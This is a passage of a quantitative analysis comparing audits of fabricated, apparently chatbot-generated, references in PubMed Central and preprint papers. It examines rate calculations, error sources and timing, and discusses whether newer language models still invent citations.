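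The twelvefold rise fits the last quarter of 2025 better than early 2026, because CIDRAP dates it "from 2023 through 2025" and Retraction Watch describes it as happening in two years. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish which later figure the team used, because the 2023 rate is only "about 4." If the unrounded rate was close to 4.5, then 56.9 would also be between 12 and 13 times as high.

Several accounts attach the twelvefold increase to the wrong measure. In July, 林 wrote that the share of papers containing fabricated citations had grown more than twelvefold. ThePrint gives the three "one in N" figures and then immediately quotes Topaz saying "a more than 12-fold increase is not sloppiness," so readers would naturally think he meant those figures. Retraction Watch also puts the twelvefold claim just before the shares without explaining that the shares measure something else. Anyone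 who checks the claim by dividing 2,828 by 277 will get about 10 and may suspect a mistake.

Other accounts use the right measure but are imprecise. The introduction to 林's June interview describes a rise from 4 to 56.9 as "more than 12-fold", though it is about fourteenfold. The University of Eastern Finland writes that the number of fabricated references grew more than twelvefold, but that figure is based on the number per 10,000 papers.

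The two measures rose by different amounts partly because affected papers came to contain more fabricated references. Dividing the fabrication rate by the number of affected papers per 10,000 gives the average:

2023: 4 / 3.54 = 1.1

early 2026: 56.9 / 36.1 = 1.6

The fabrication rate rose about fourteenfold between 2023 and early 2026 because the share of papers affected grew about tenfold and each affected paper had about 1.4 times as many fabricated references. Rounding can't explain the increase per affected paper, since even a 2023 rate of 4.5 would give an average of only 1.3 fabricated references.

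One possible reason is that authors increasingly asked chatbots for several references at once. But a few papers with many fabricated references could have had the same effect. If early 2026 had about 380 affected papers, as estimated below, ten papers with 18 fabricated references each would raise the average from 1.1 to nearly 1.6.

### Estimating the missing year

None of the accounts gives a 2024 figure for either measure, although the rise began that year. The totals allow a rough estimate of the share of papers affected in 2024. If the 2,471,758 papers appeared at an even pace over the audit's 1,145 days, the published shares give the number of affected papers for every other period, and subtracting those from the total of 2,810 leaves the number for 2024.

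| Period | Estimated papers | Estimated affected papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 788,000 | 280 |
| 2024 | 790,000 | 430 |
| 2025 | 788,000 | 1,720 |
| Early 2026 | 106,000 | 380 |

This puts the 2024 share at about 5.4 per 10,000, or one in 1,840. The estimate is sensitive to the assumption of an even pace, because the 2024 number is calculated by subtracting three others that are similar in size or larger. The 2024 share would be 4.2 per 10,000 if the number of papers grew by 5% a year, and 6.7 if it shrank by 5% a year.

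All three estimates are much closer to the 2023 share than to the 2025 share. Columbia Nursing describes the sharpest increase as "beginning mid-2024," which is compatible with these numbers if the increase started then but mostly happened later. If the share stayed at 3.5 per 10,000 through the first half of 2024, the second half would have averaged about 7.3, roughly double, and most of the climb to 36.1 would have come in 2025.

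The same approach gives a rough fabrication rate for all of 2025. Subtracting the estimates for the other periods from the 4,046 fabricated references leaves about 3,130 for 2024 and 2025. If affected papers in 2024 had an average of 1.1 to 1.6 fabricated references, the rate was about 6 to 9 per 10,000 in 2024 and 31 to 34 in 2025.

On this estimate, the full-year rate rose about eightfold from 2023 to 2025. The twelvefold figure is higher because it compares the average for all of 2023 with only the last quarter of 2025, after the rate had been climbing for most of the year. It is a fair measure of the rise by the end of 2025, but not of the difference between the two full years.

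### Which papers belong to which period

To calculate a rate for each period, the team had to assign every paper a date. A paper may have different dates for its online publication, its journal issue and its release in PMC. The accounts do not specify which kind of date the team used.

The choice of publication date matters most near the boundary between two periods. A paper that went online in December 2025 and appeared in a February 2026 issue could belong to either of the last two periods. Some issues are also dated only by year, and a program that treated those dates as 1 January would put too many papers in the first quarter. Neither problem is likely to make a flat rate look like a twelvefold rise, but either could shift the apparent start of the rise by a few months, which affects the argument about its cause.

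The length of each period on the team's chart is also unclear. Columbia Nursing says in its caption that each data point represents one calendar month, but it dates the last point 1 January to 18 February 2026. If the points were monthly, January would have its own. Practical Neurology attributes the figure of 51.3 to the fourth quarter of 2025, so the points are probably quarterly and the caption is probably wrong.

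Quarterly points would make the chart less erratic than monthly ones, but also less precise about timing. On the even-pace estimate, a quarter in 2023 contained about 79 fabricated references. Chance could move that count up or down by about 22%, so quarterly rates between roughly 3 and 5 per 10,000 would be consistent with no real change. A single month would have about 26 fabricated references, and chance could move its rate by nearly 40%. If the points are quarterly, "mid-2024" can't be much more precise than the second or third quarter of that year.

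### The last seven weeks

The 2026 point has an open symbol because it covers only seven weeks of an incomplete year. Chance adds only modest uncertainty to the rate, even though the period contains fewer papers than a full year. About 380 of 106,000 papers were affected, which gives a usual 95% interval for the share of one in 308 to one in 252.

A more serious concern is that the papers already in the archive may not have been representative. Some journals take longer than others to deposit articles, so a paper from early February could easily have been missing when the team collected its data. The archived papers would have come mainly from journals that deposit quickly. If these are mostly large open-access journals, where Topaz says fabricated references are concentrated, the figure may be too high and could fall as slower journals add their papers. This is an inference, which the team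 could test by repeating the audit on the same seven weeks.

Comparing the seven-week figure with the 2025 figure also overstates the change at the start of 2026, because the 2025 figure, one in 458 papers, is an average for the whole year. The share of affected papers rose 65% from that average, to one in 277. Between the last quarter of 2025 and those seven weeks, the fabrication rate rose only 11%, from 51.3 to 56.9. If affected papers in that quarter also averaged 1.6 fabricated references, about one paper in 307 was already affected by then.

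Even the 11% may not be a real increase. Fabricated references come in clusters, so the rate varies more than the number of affected papers, because a single paper can add many to the count. On the even-pace estimate, chance alone could produce a difference of at least 7 per 10,000 between the two periods, and the observed difference is 5.6. The rate in early 2026 was clearly far above its 2023 level, but these figures can't show whether it was still rising.

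### Could wrong verdicts have produced the rise?

The 91% precision implies that about 364 verdicts were wrong. Their effect on the trend depends on when the papers containing those references appeared. The last row of this table uses the estimate of about 199,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

| Assumption about the 364 errors | Corrected rate, 2023 | Corrected rate, last quarter of 2025 | Rise |
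|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of verdicts are wrong in every period | 3.6 | 46.7 | 12.8-fold |
| Errors are spread evenly over all papers | 2.5 | 49.8 | about 20-fold |
| All errors are in the last quarter of 2025 | 4 | 33 | about 8-fold |

The second row is probably closer to the truth than the first. In any year, a foreign-language title or a faulty PMID can cause the system to flag a real reference as fabricated. If such errors were spread evenly, there would be about 1.5 for every 10,000 papers. Subtracting them would cut the rate of 4 by more than a third but barely change the rate of 51.3, so the rise would be steeper than the published figures suggest.

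The last row uses an assumption deliberately biased against the audit, placing all the errors expected over more than three years in a single quarter. Even then, the rate rises about eightfold.

Wrong verdicts cannot account for the rise unless the validation itself failed. If the true rate had stayed at 4 per 10,000 throughout, the whole corpus would contain about 990 fabricated references, regardless of when the papers appeared. The other 3,060 or so that the system flagged would be errors, and its precision would be about 24%. The reviewers would then have been wrong about most of the references they confirmed as fabricated.

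The 2023 rate is much less certain. About 315 of the references flagged as fabricated came from 2023 papers, and if errors were spread evenly, around 116 of those flags were wrong. A random sample of 500 flagged references would include only about 39 from 2023, too few to measure precision for that year accurately. Every multiple in the news reports divides by the 2023 rate, so even a small error in that rate changes the result a lot. It is safer to describe the rise as "from about 4 to more than 50 per 10,000" than to give a single multiple.

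### Errors that change with time

An error can create an upward trend only if it becomes more common over time. This could happen with references to very new articles. Suppose an author cites an article before PubMed has a record for it, and matching software attaches the PMID of a similar article. If the citing paper appeared in 2023, the title search would probably find the cited article, because the databases would have added it by the time of the audit. If the citing paper appeared in February 2026, the cited article might still be missing, and the system would classify a real reference as fabricated. This would raise the rate in the latest months, but the delays in adding records would have to be very long to explain an increase that began in mid-2024.

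Changes in the matching software are harder to rule out. If a large publisher adopted software with looser matching in 2024, more fabricated references would have received PMIDs and entered the audit. The measured rate would then have risen even if authors had submitted the same number of fabricated references as before. Human reviewers would not have detected this effect, because the additional references really would be fabricated.

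A change in the proportion of fabricated references with a PMID could produce a 12.8-fold rise on its own only if that proportion also rose 12.8-fold. It can't exceed 100%, so it would have to start below 8%, which is possible but extreme. The team could look for such a change by calculating the share of all references with a PMID in each quarter. The overall share was 77%, and a sudden jump in 2024 would be a warning sign.

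Better chatbots could have had a similar effect. Early models may have invented more references that resembled nothing in PubMed, which matching software would have left without a PMID. If later models more often distorted real references but kept the journal and volume, the audit would have been able to detect more of their fabrications. The count would then reflect both a rise in fabricated references and a shift toward more convincing ones.

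Older fabricated references have had more time to acquire phantom entries in Google Scholar, which could hide them and distort the trend. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a nonexistent work attributed to two education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, who had published on similar subjects. Tay found that some papers citing it dated from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though most people would have blamed a language model. He warns that Google Scholar's practice of creating entries for such works can "pollute" the web.

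Google Scholar entries could explain the whole rise only if they hid about 92% of the fabrications from 2023 and none of those from late 2025. The number of entries should also grow with time, so papers from January 2023 should show fewer fabrications than papers from December 2023, but Columbia Nursing reports a stable rate throughout that year. Google Scholar may have made the rise look somewhat steeper, but it doesn't explain a flat year followed by a sudden climb well.

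Longer reference lists are an even weaker explanation. Both measures are per paper, so they would rise if authors cited more works, but reference lists would have had to become about fourteen times as long to explain the increase from 4 to 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers. At the corpus average of 39.3 checked references per paper, those rates equal about one fabrication in 98,000 references and one in 6,900.

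### Do the dates fit language models?

The rate began to climb in mid-2024, and Topaz and colleagues argue that this timing points to language models. CIDRAP quotes their reasoning that the models became broadly available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so papers written with AI "would appear in PubMed Central from mid-2024 onward."

Publication delay alone doesn't fully explain the timing of the rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A paper submitted that day would have come out between 10 March and 18 June 2023 if publication took 100 to 200 days. The first affected papers would therefore be expected in the spring of 2023, about a year before the rise.

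| Submission date | Publication after 100 days | Publication after 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 10 March 2023 | 18 June 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | 9 April 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

The argument works only if the delay starts around the end of 2023. Counting back from 1 July 2024 gives submission dates between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT became available.

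The effect could plausibly have taken that long. Researchers often spend months writing a paper before they submit it, and the delay of 100 to 200 days may not include time lost to rejection by other journals. They also did not all start using chatbots at once. The Decoder puts the argument more carefully, saying that AI-generated text would not reach the archive "in large numbers" until mid-2024. A few affected papers could therefore have appeared in 2023 without noticeably changing the existing rate.

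With these additions, the argument is plausible but harder to test. The publication delay can be measured, but the audit did not measure how long researchers took to adopt chatbots. If the rise had started in late 2023 or early 2025, a different guess about adoption could have explained that too. ThePrint avoids the problem by writing that AI writing tools "emerged in 2024," which makes the match look closer than it is.

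Most papers published in January or February 2023 must have been submitted before ChatGPT's release, so they give a rough idea of the rate without it. The rate was about the same at the end of that year. Early chatbots were notoriously bad at references, but they had no visible effect on the rate in their first year. The later rise is therefore more likely to have come from more authors using chatbots, and relying on them more, than from the models getting worse.

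Tay's example shows that nonexistent works were already circulating before ChatGPT. Some of the 2023 references will have been false alarms, but unless nearly all were, authors were citing nonexistent works at a low rate before chatbots could have contributed much. This complicates what Topaz told 林, which was that older reference problems were mostly careless mistakes about real articles, such as a wrong page number, whereas AI produces references to articles that don't exist.

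### Paper mills and changes in indexing

According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues name increased paper mill activity and changes in journal indexing as possible contributors. They do not claim to have established the cause, but Topaz told 林 in an interview that paper mills and changes in indexing and peer review had also pushed the rate up. He added that the causes reinforce one another, because fabricated references from a chatbot or a mill get into print only when journals fail to check them.

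Paper mills existed long before 2024, so they explain the rise only if they became much more active or changed how they worked. If mills started using chatbots, the resulting rise would still be due to language models. Mills would be a separate explanation only if they began inventing references some other way around mid-2024, and the accounts of the audit contain no evidence of that.

Changes in indexing could also have raised the rate, even if no author behaved differently. If PMC began accepting many journals with poor checks in 2024, their papers would raise the average. But those journals would need a very high rate to explain the whole increase. Suppose they supplied 10% of the papers in early 2026, and 3.5 per 10,000 papers in all other journals still had a fabricated reference. About one in 30 papers in the new journals would need to have one to bring the overall share to 36.1 per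 10,000. If the new journals supplied 20% of the papers, the figure would be about one in 60.

A shift of papers between publishers could not easily have produced the fourteenfold rise, because the differences between existing publishers are too small. Even with one publisher's rate more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals, nearly all papers would have had to move from journals like these to a publisher like that one. A smaller shift towards weaker journals may well have contributed.

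As Badalova and Mayr note, Zhao and colleagues' audit also found an increase, particularly after mid-2024, in a set of collections that included preprint archives outside PMC's control. This is evidence against indexing as the main cause. Topaz's team could test the indexing explanation directly by recalculating the rate using only journals with papers in the corpus in every quarter since the start of 2023. If the rise remained about as steep, new journals could not be the cause.

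The same files could provide a better test of the timing argument. Many journals print the date they received each manuscript, and publishers can include it in the XML. Plotting fabricated references by that date would remove the effect of publication delay and show whether the rise began among papers submitted in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, or about a year later.

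## Why other audits found far more

The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references in more than three years of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 for August 2025 alone. Both teams used the PMC Open Access subset and looked for titles that match no publication, so most of the difference must come from how they checked.

### How Zhao and colleagues counted

Zhao's team examined 111 million references from four collections. Three are preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, from which the team took a random 10% of papers published since 2020 to save computing time.

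| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Their method needs a title but no identifier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, explain that they dropped the 18.2% of references that had no explicit title. For each of the others, a program searched a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and retrieved the 20 most similar records. It accepted a record as the cited work if any of these rules held:

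- The two titles differ by at most three single-character changes.
- The longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits.
- The insertions and deletions needed to turn one title into the other come to at most 10% of their combined length.

These rules can pass fabricated references and fail real ones. If the index contains a work called "Heart failure," a fabricated title that begins with those words could pass. The shortened vitamin D title from the earlier example would fail, although the trial exists in that example, because the full title has 59 extra characters, or 40% of the combined length.

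References that failed went through more steps, and the share without a match shrank each time.

| Step | References still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Search the index by title | 4.9% |
| Remove non-academic references with GPT-4o-mini | 2.33% |
| Extract the titles again and repeat the search | 1.54% |
| Search Google Scholar | The final pool, charted by month for each collection |

In the last step, a work that Google Scholar listed only as a citation could still pass if it had at least three citations or if at least three records contained its exact title.

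That threshold should stop most fabrications that several authors get independently from chatbots, because models rarely invent the same work twice. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 50 published passages that had contained a fabricated reference. The titles the models produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Subtracting the errors that were always there

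The final pool still contains many real works, such as the vitamin D trial. Rather than try to remove them all, Zhao's team measured how much the unmatched share had risen since November 2022 and attributed the increase to language models. They assumed that authors shortened titles and cited obscure journals about as often in 2025 as before ChatGPT.

If 80 of every 100,000 references were unmatched in November 2022 and 350 were unmatched in August 2025, the estimate would be 270 fabricated references per 100,000, or 0.27%. It wouldn't show which of the 350 were fabricated.

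The actual calculation also allows for changes in which journals authors cite:

U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, and α is a constant. The term γᵥ is a separate constant for each cited journal or other venue v. It absorbs the fact that the databases cover some journals poorly, so the estimate doesn't rise merely because authors cite those journals more. The remaining term, εₜ, is the change in month t since November 2022, which is the estimated share of fabricated references. Multiplying it by the month's total number of references, Rₜ, gives the estimated number:

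Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ

The study's best-known figure, 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, is the sum of these monthly estimates across the four collections. It is partly a forecast, because Zhao and colleagues filled in the end of the year using an exponential curve fitted to the monthly numbers.

### Is 8,140 a count from the sample?

The figure of 8,140 must be an estimate for the whole archive, scaled up about tenfold from the sample. The 19.2 million sampled references, spread over the 68 months to August 2025, average about 283,000 a month, and 0.27% of that is about 760. At the same rate, a month with 8,140 would have about 3 million references in total, which is close to the average of 3.4 million a month that the Lancet team extracted from the full subset.

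Scaling up the sample adds little random error. If the August sample contained about 814 more unmatched references than the baseline predicts, that number would typically vary by less than 10% by chance, or somewhat more if fabrications cluster in particular papers. But the scaled figure for PubMed Central makes up 64% of the August total for the four collections. If that share held all year, PubMed Central would account for about 94,000 of the 146,932.

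### The two audits on one scale

The Lancet team reported 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. There are several ways to convert Zhao's August result to the same scale.

| Calculation | Assumption | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | Multiple of 51.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% of all references | 50.8 references per paper, the Lancet corpus average | 1,370 | 27 |
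| 8,140 divided by papers published | 66,900 papers in August, if the Lancet corpus grew at an even pace | 1,220 | 24 |
| 0.27% of references with a PMID only | 39.3 per paper, and no fabrications among the rest | 1,060 | 21 |

By the first calculation, there was one fabricated reference for every seven papers. The Lancet rate is one for every 195.

The two sets of papers are not quite equivalent, because Zhao's team left out preprints stored in PubMed Central and used only papers with certain licences. All three calculations ignore this difference, but the team's sample averages 51.3 references per paper, almost the same as the Lancet corpus.

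The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, because the table compares Zhao's August figure with a Lancet figure for October to December, and the Lancet rate was rising through 2025. The gap would be between 31-fold and 44-fold if Zhao's figure were compared with the estimated Lancet average for all of 2025, which is 31 to 34 per 10,000. The Lancet rate in August was probably between that average and 51.3.

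The gap is much smaller when measured by affected papers. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. PubMed Central is probably near the bottom of that range, since papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by only 1.43 points there. A 2-point increase would mean 200 affected papers per 10,000, about 5.5 times the Lancet figure of 36.1 for early 2026.

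A method that misses most fabricated references would produce this pattern. Suppose it catches 4% of them and each affected paper contains five. The chance of catching at least one in a given paper is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. The method would then undercount fabricated references 25-fold but affected papers only about fivefold.

### What explains the gap

The Lancet count depends on the true number of fabricated references, the share of them that have a PMID, the share of those that the system catches, and the system's precision.

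Lancet count = true number × share with a PMID × recall / precision

If the true number is 27 times the Lancet count and precision is 91%, recall multiplied by the share with a PMID must be about 3.4%. The implied PMID share depends on recall, which is unknown.

| Recall | Share of fabricated references with a PMID |
|---|---|
| 81% | 4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 20% | 17% |

Low shares like these are plausible. In the study of NeurIPS papers described earlier, the main fault in 4 of 100 fabricated citations was a valid identifier that led to an unrelated paper. That share is close to the one in the first row, but it is weak support because computer science authors rarely use PMIDs.

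Zhao's team could test this explanation because the PubMed Central files they used contain PMIDs. They would count the unmatched references in the latest papers that have a PMID, and subtract the number expected at the 2022 rate. If about 4% of the excess had a PMID, the PMID requirement would explain nearly the whole gap. A share of 50% would mean that the two methods differ greatly even on references that both can check.

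The audits might well differ on some references, because the Lancet system could miss fabricated references that its filters removed or that matched phantom entries in Google Scholar. Zhao's team found that these entries increased steeply from mid-2024 in all four collections. Under the team's rule, a work with only one or two citations still counts as nonexistent.

Topaz's team dropped the PMID requirement in its later test of chatbots. The team searched for every title the models generated, using a similarity threshold nearly equivalent to Zhao's 10% rule, and checked every candidate match by hand. This was feasible for 24,518 responses but would be far harder for the 28.5 million references that the audit excluded.

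### Could Zhao's estimate be too high?

Zhao's subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay about as common as they were in 2022. Anything else that made real references harder to match would also inflate the estimate of fabrication.

New publications are one possible cause. By the time of the study, the databases had had years to add works cited in 2022 but only months to add those cited in August 2025. Google Scholar probably found most of the recent works, but any it missed would inflate the later figures.

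Chatbots can also reword the titles of real papers. If an author cites a real trial under a reworded title and the publisher's software attaches the right PMID, the Lancet system could match the reference to the paper and clear it. Zhao's system would leave the reference unmatched if the wording differed by more than 10%. Chatbots have probably made such rewording more common since 2022, so some of these references would be counted in the excess.

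Because foreign-language journals were a known problem in the PubMed Central data, Zhao and colleagues excluded any reference to a venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This filter removes many real but obscure works, but it also removes fabricated references that name an invented journal, so it probably lowers the estimate.

They also checked some references by hand. Eight students took 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, and searched the internet for each work without using language models. The share that they judged nonexistent should roughly equal

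p = ε / (ε + u),

where ε is the estimated share of fabricated references and u is the unmatched share before ChatGPT. The chart for PubMed Central has an axis marked from 0.05% to 0.35%. If the August 2025 value was near the top, u was about 0.08% and p should be about 77%. These are inferences from the axis, not published values.

Zhao's team says the students' results were "broadly consistent" with the expected shares. This is the best evidence against a large inflation. If ordinary errors had caused the whole increase, they would have become more than four times as common, and the students would have found almost all the sampled works. However, a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and students, like a program, can fail to find an obscure paper.

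Even if half of the excess were ordinary errors, Zhao's rate would still be at least ten times the Lancet rate. The PMID requirement is probably the largest reason for the gap, and fabrications that the Lancet system missed probably account for much of the rest.

### Individual references or a total

In the Lancet audit, Topaz's team judged references individually, so an editor can look up a reference, ask the authors about it and correct the paper. The team could also find patterns among authors, such as the 11 papers in one surgical journal. But the total omits every fabricated reference the system could not check or failed to catch.

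Zhao's design estimates the total, including fabricated references without identifiers. Its individual verdicts can also be less accurate, because the subtraction removes errors that are equally common in both periods. But it cannot show that a particular reference is fabricated. If p is 77%, treating every unmatched reference from August 2025 as fabricated would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time, compared with about 9% of the time for the Lancet verdicts.

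Zhao's method would also be a poor way to study fabrication before ChatGPT, because the team assumes that none of the unmatched references from that period came from language models and counts any that people invented as part of the baseline. The Lancet system can detect invented references from any year if they have a PMID.

### Nature's estimate

Nature published another estimate in April 2026, a month before the Lancet audit. Retraction Watch summarises it as tens of thousands of publications from 2025 that "might include invalid references generated by AI," and Badalova and Mayr describe it similarly. Neither summary gives the sample or the method, so the estimate can't be put on the scale used above.

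It seems to imply a higher share of affected papers than the Lancet audit found. At the Lancet share for 2025, one in 458, even 20,000 affected publications would require about 9.2 million publications that year, nearly a quarter of all the records in PubMed at the start of 2026. "Invalid" may cover more than nonexistent works, which would explain part of the difference.

### Agreement on timing, and evidence on the cause

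Both audits found a steep rise beginning in mid-2024, despite their different totals. Zhao's method does not use PMIDs, so a change in how publishers assign them is unlikely to have created the rise.

Zhao's results also weaken the Lancet team's argument that publication delay explains why the rise came so long after ChatGPT's release. Preprints are posted without waiting for peer review, so a rise caused by the same change in behaviour should have appeared in them several months earlier. Zhao and colleagues found that it began in mid-2024 in the preprint collections too. That date is too vague to rule out a short lag, but publication delay can't be the main reason for the gap.

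Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that chatbots changed. Around that time, developers were adding web search and research assistants that generate citations automatically, which may have led more authors to take references from chatbots. This is plausible, but the team did not test it.

The researchers tested whether fabricated references are more common where authors use language models more. They ran Pangram's detection software on 127,182 arXiv abstracts and averaged the scores within each subfield. They then subtracted each subfield's pre-ChatGPT average, because some human writing resembles a model's. Subfields with higher estimated use tended to have more fabricated references. The correlation was 0.441 with Pangram's software and 0.363 with a different detection method.

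Estimated chatbot use accounts for about 19% of the variation between subfields (the correlation is 0.441, and 0.441² = 0.19). Errors in the detection scores would tend to weaken the measured relationship, so the real one may be stronger. But subfields that use chatbots heavily may differ in other ways, for example by attracting more inexperienced authors. Individual manuscripts with higher scores also had more fabricated references, which makes differences between subfields a less likely explanation. All of this evidence comes from arXiv, so it is only indirect evidence that chatbot use has the same effect in medicine.

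Inexperience seems to matter. In PubMed Central, last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 27.4% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The difference was over 60% in each of the preprint collections. By 2025 the gap had largely disappeared, because these authors had increased their output faster than others. This is consistent with authors using language models to write papers, though paper mills that sell authorship to little-published researchers might produce a similar pattern.

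Peer review removes few fabricated references. Zhao's team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references survived. The sample included only preprints that a journal had accepted, so the estimate doesn't cover papers that journals rejected. The survival of so many fabricated references helps explain why their rate was no lower in PubMed Central than in bioRxiv, even though reviewers had seen the PubMed Central papers.

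The two audits may disagree about which journals have the most fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that they are concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. Zhao's team ranked journals by how often their papers become highly cited, and found that the rate was highest in the bottom tenth and lowest in the top tenth. In between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. Both could be right, since large publishers own journals at many levels.

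### Has the rise continued?

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch wrote in the headline of its *Weekend reads* (2026) that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past." Judging by the subject and the dates, the headline probably refers to a study published earlier that month. Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known claims about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

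One of the claims came from Walters and Wilder, who found in 2023 that ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model fabricated 55% of its citations. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any. Queen and Zou class the claim as expired, which means the fitted effect had fallen to at most a fifth of its original size by September 2026. For this claim, that would be a fabrication rate of at most about 11%. They add that some models still fabricate citations.

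Topaz and colleagues reached a much less optimistic result in September 2026. They tested models released up to May 2026, without web search, and found that 55.4% of all responses were fabricated. Among the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

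The tasks probably explain part of the difference between the studies. Walters and Wilder asked for a short literature review, so a model could choose well-known works. Topaz's team asked for the one reference missing from a specific passage, and 50 of the 69 passages had originally cited a work that does not exist. There may be no well-known paper that fits such a passage. Queen and Zou also included newer models and found that fabrication in niche subjects had decreased but not disappeared.

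Neither study measures published papers. Better models will reduce the number of fabricated references in print only if authors use them and don't cancel out the improvement by relying on them more. Models improved between 2023 and 2025, yet Zhao's estimates kept rising, with no sign of levelling off. Topaz's team cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of help from a language model. That leaves little room for more authors to start using models, so any further increase in use would have to come mainly from authors handing over more of their work, including their references.

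There is little evidence from papers themselves after the Lancet audit's cut-off of 18 February 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* found that verified fabrications at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they affected 2.3% of papers. The team counted both nonexistent works and real titles with false authors as fabrications. They obtained their data on 1 April 2026, so the 2026 papers date from about the same time as the last ones in the audit.

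In a later case, the organisers of ACL 2026, a language processing conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks, according to Badalova and Mayr. They found these before publication, so the case shows that authors were still submitting fabricated references, but not that more of them were reaching print.

No one seems to have done a count for a large collection of papers published since February 2026, so it is unknown whether the rise has continued. Any effect from the newest models would also take time to appear, because medical papers spend months in peer review. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, remarks that Queen and Zou's results would probably have been stale if their study had spent that long in review. With a delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, a manuscript submitted on 30 September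 2026 would come out between 8 January and 18 April 2027, so most papers published in 2026 will reflect what authors did with older models.
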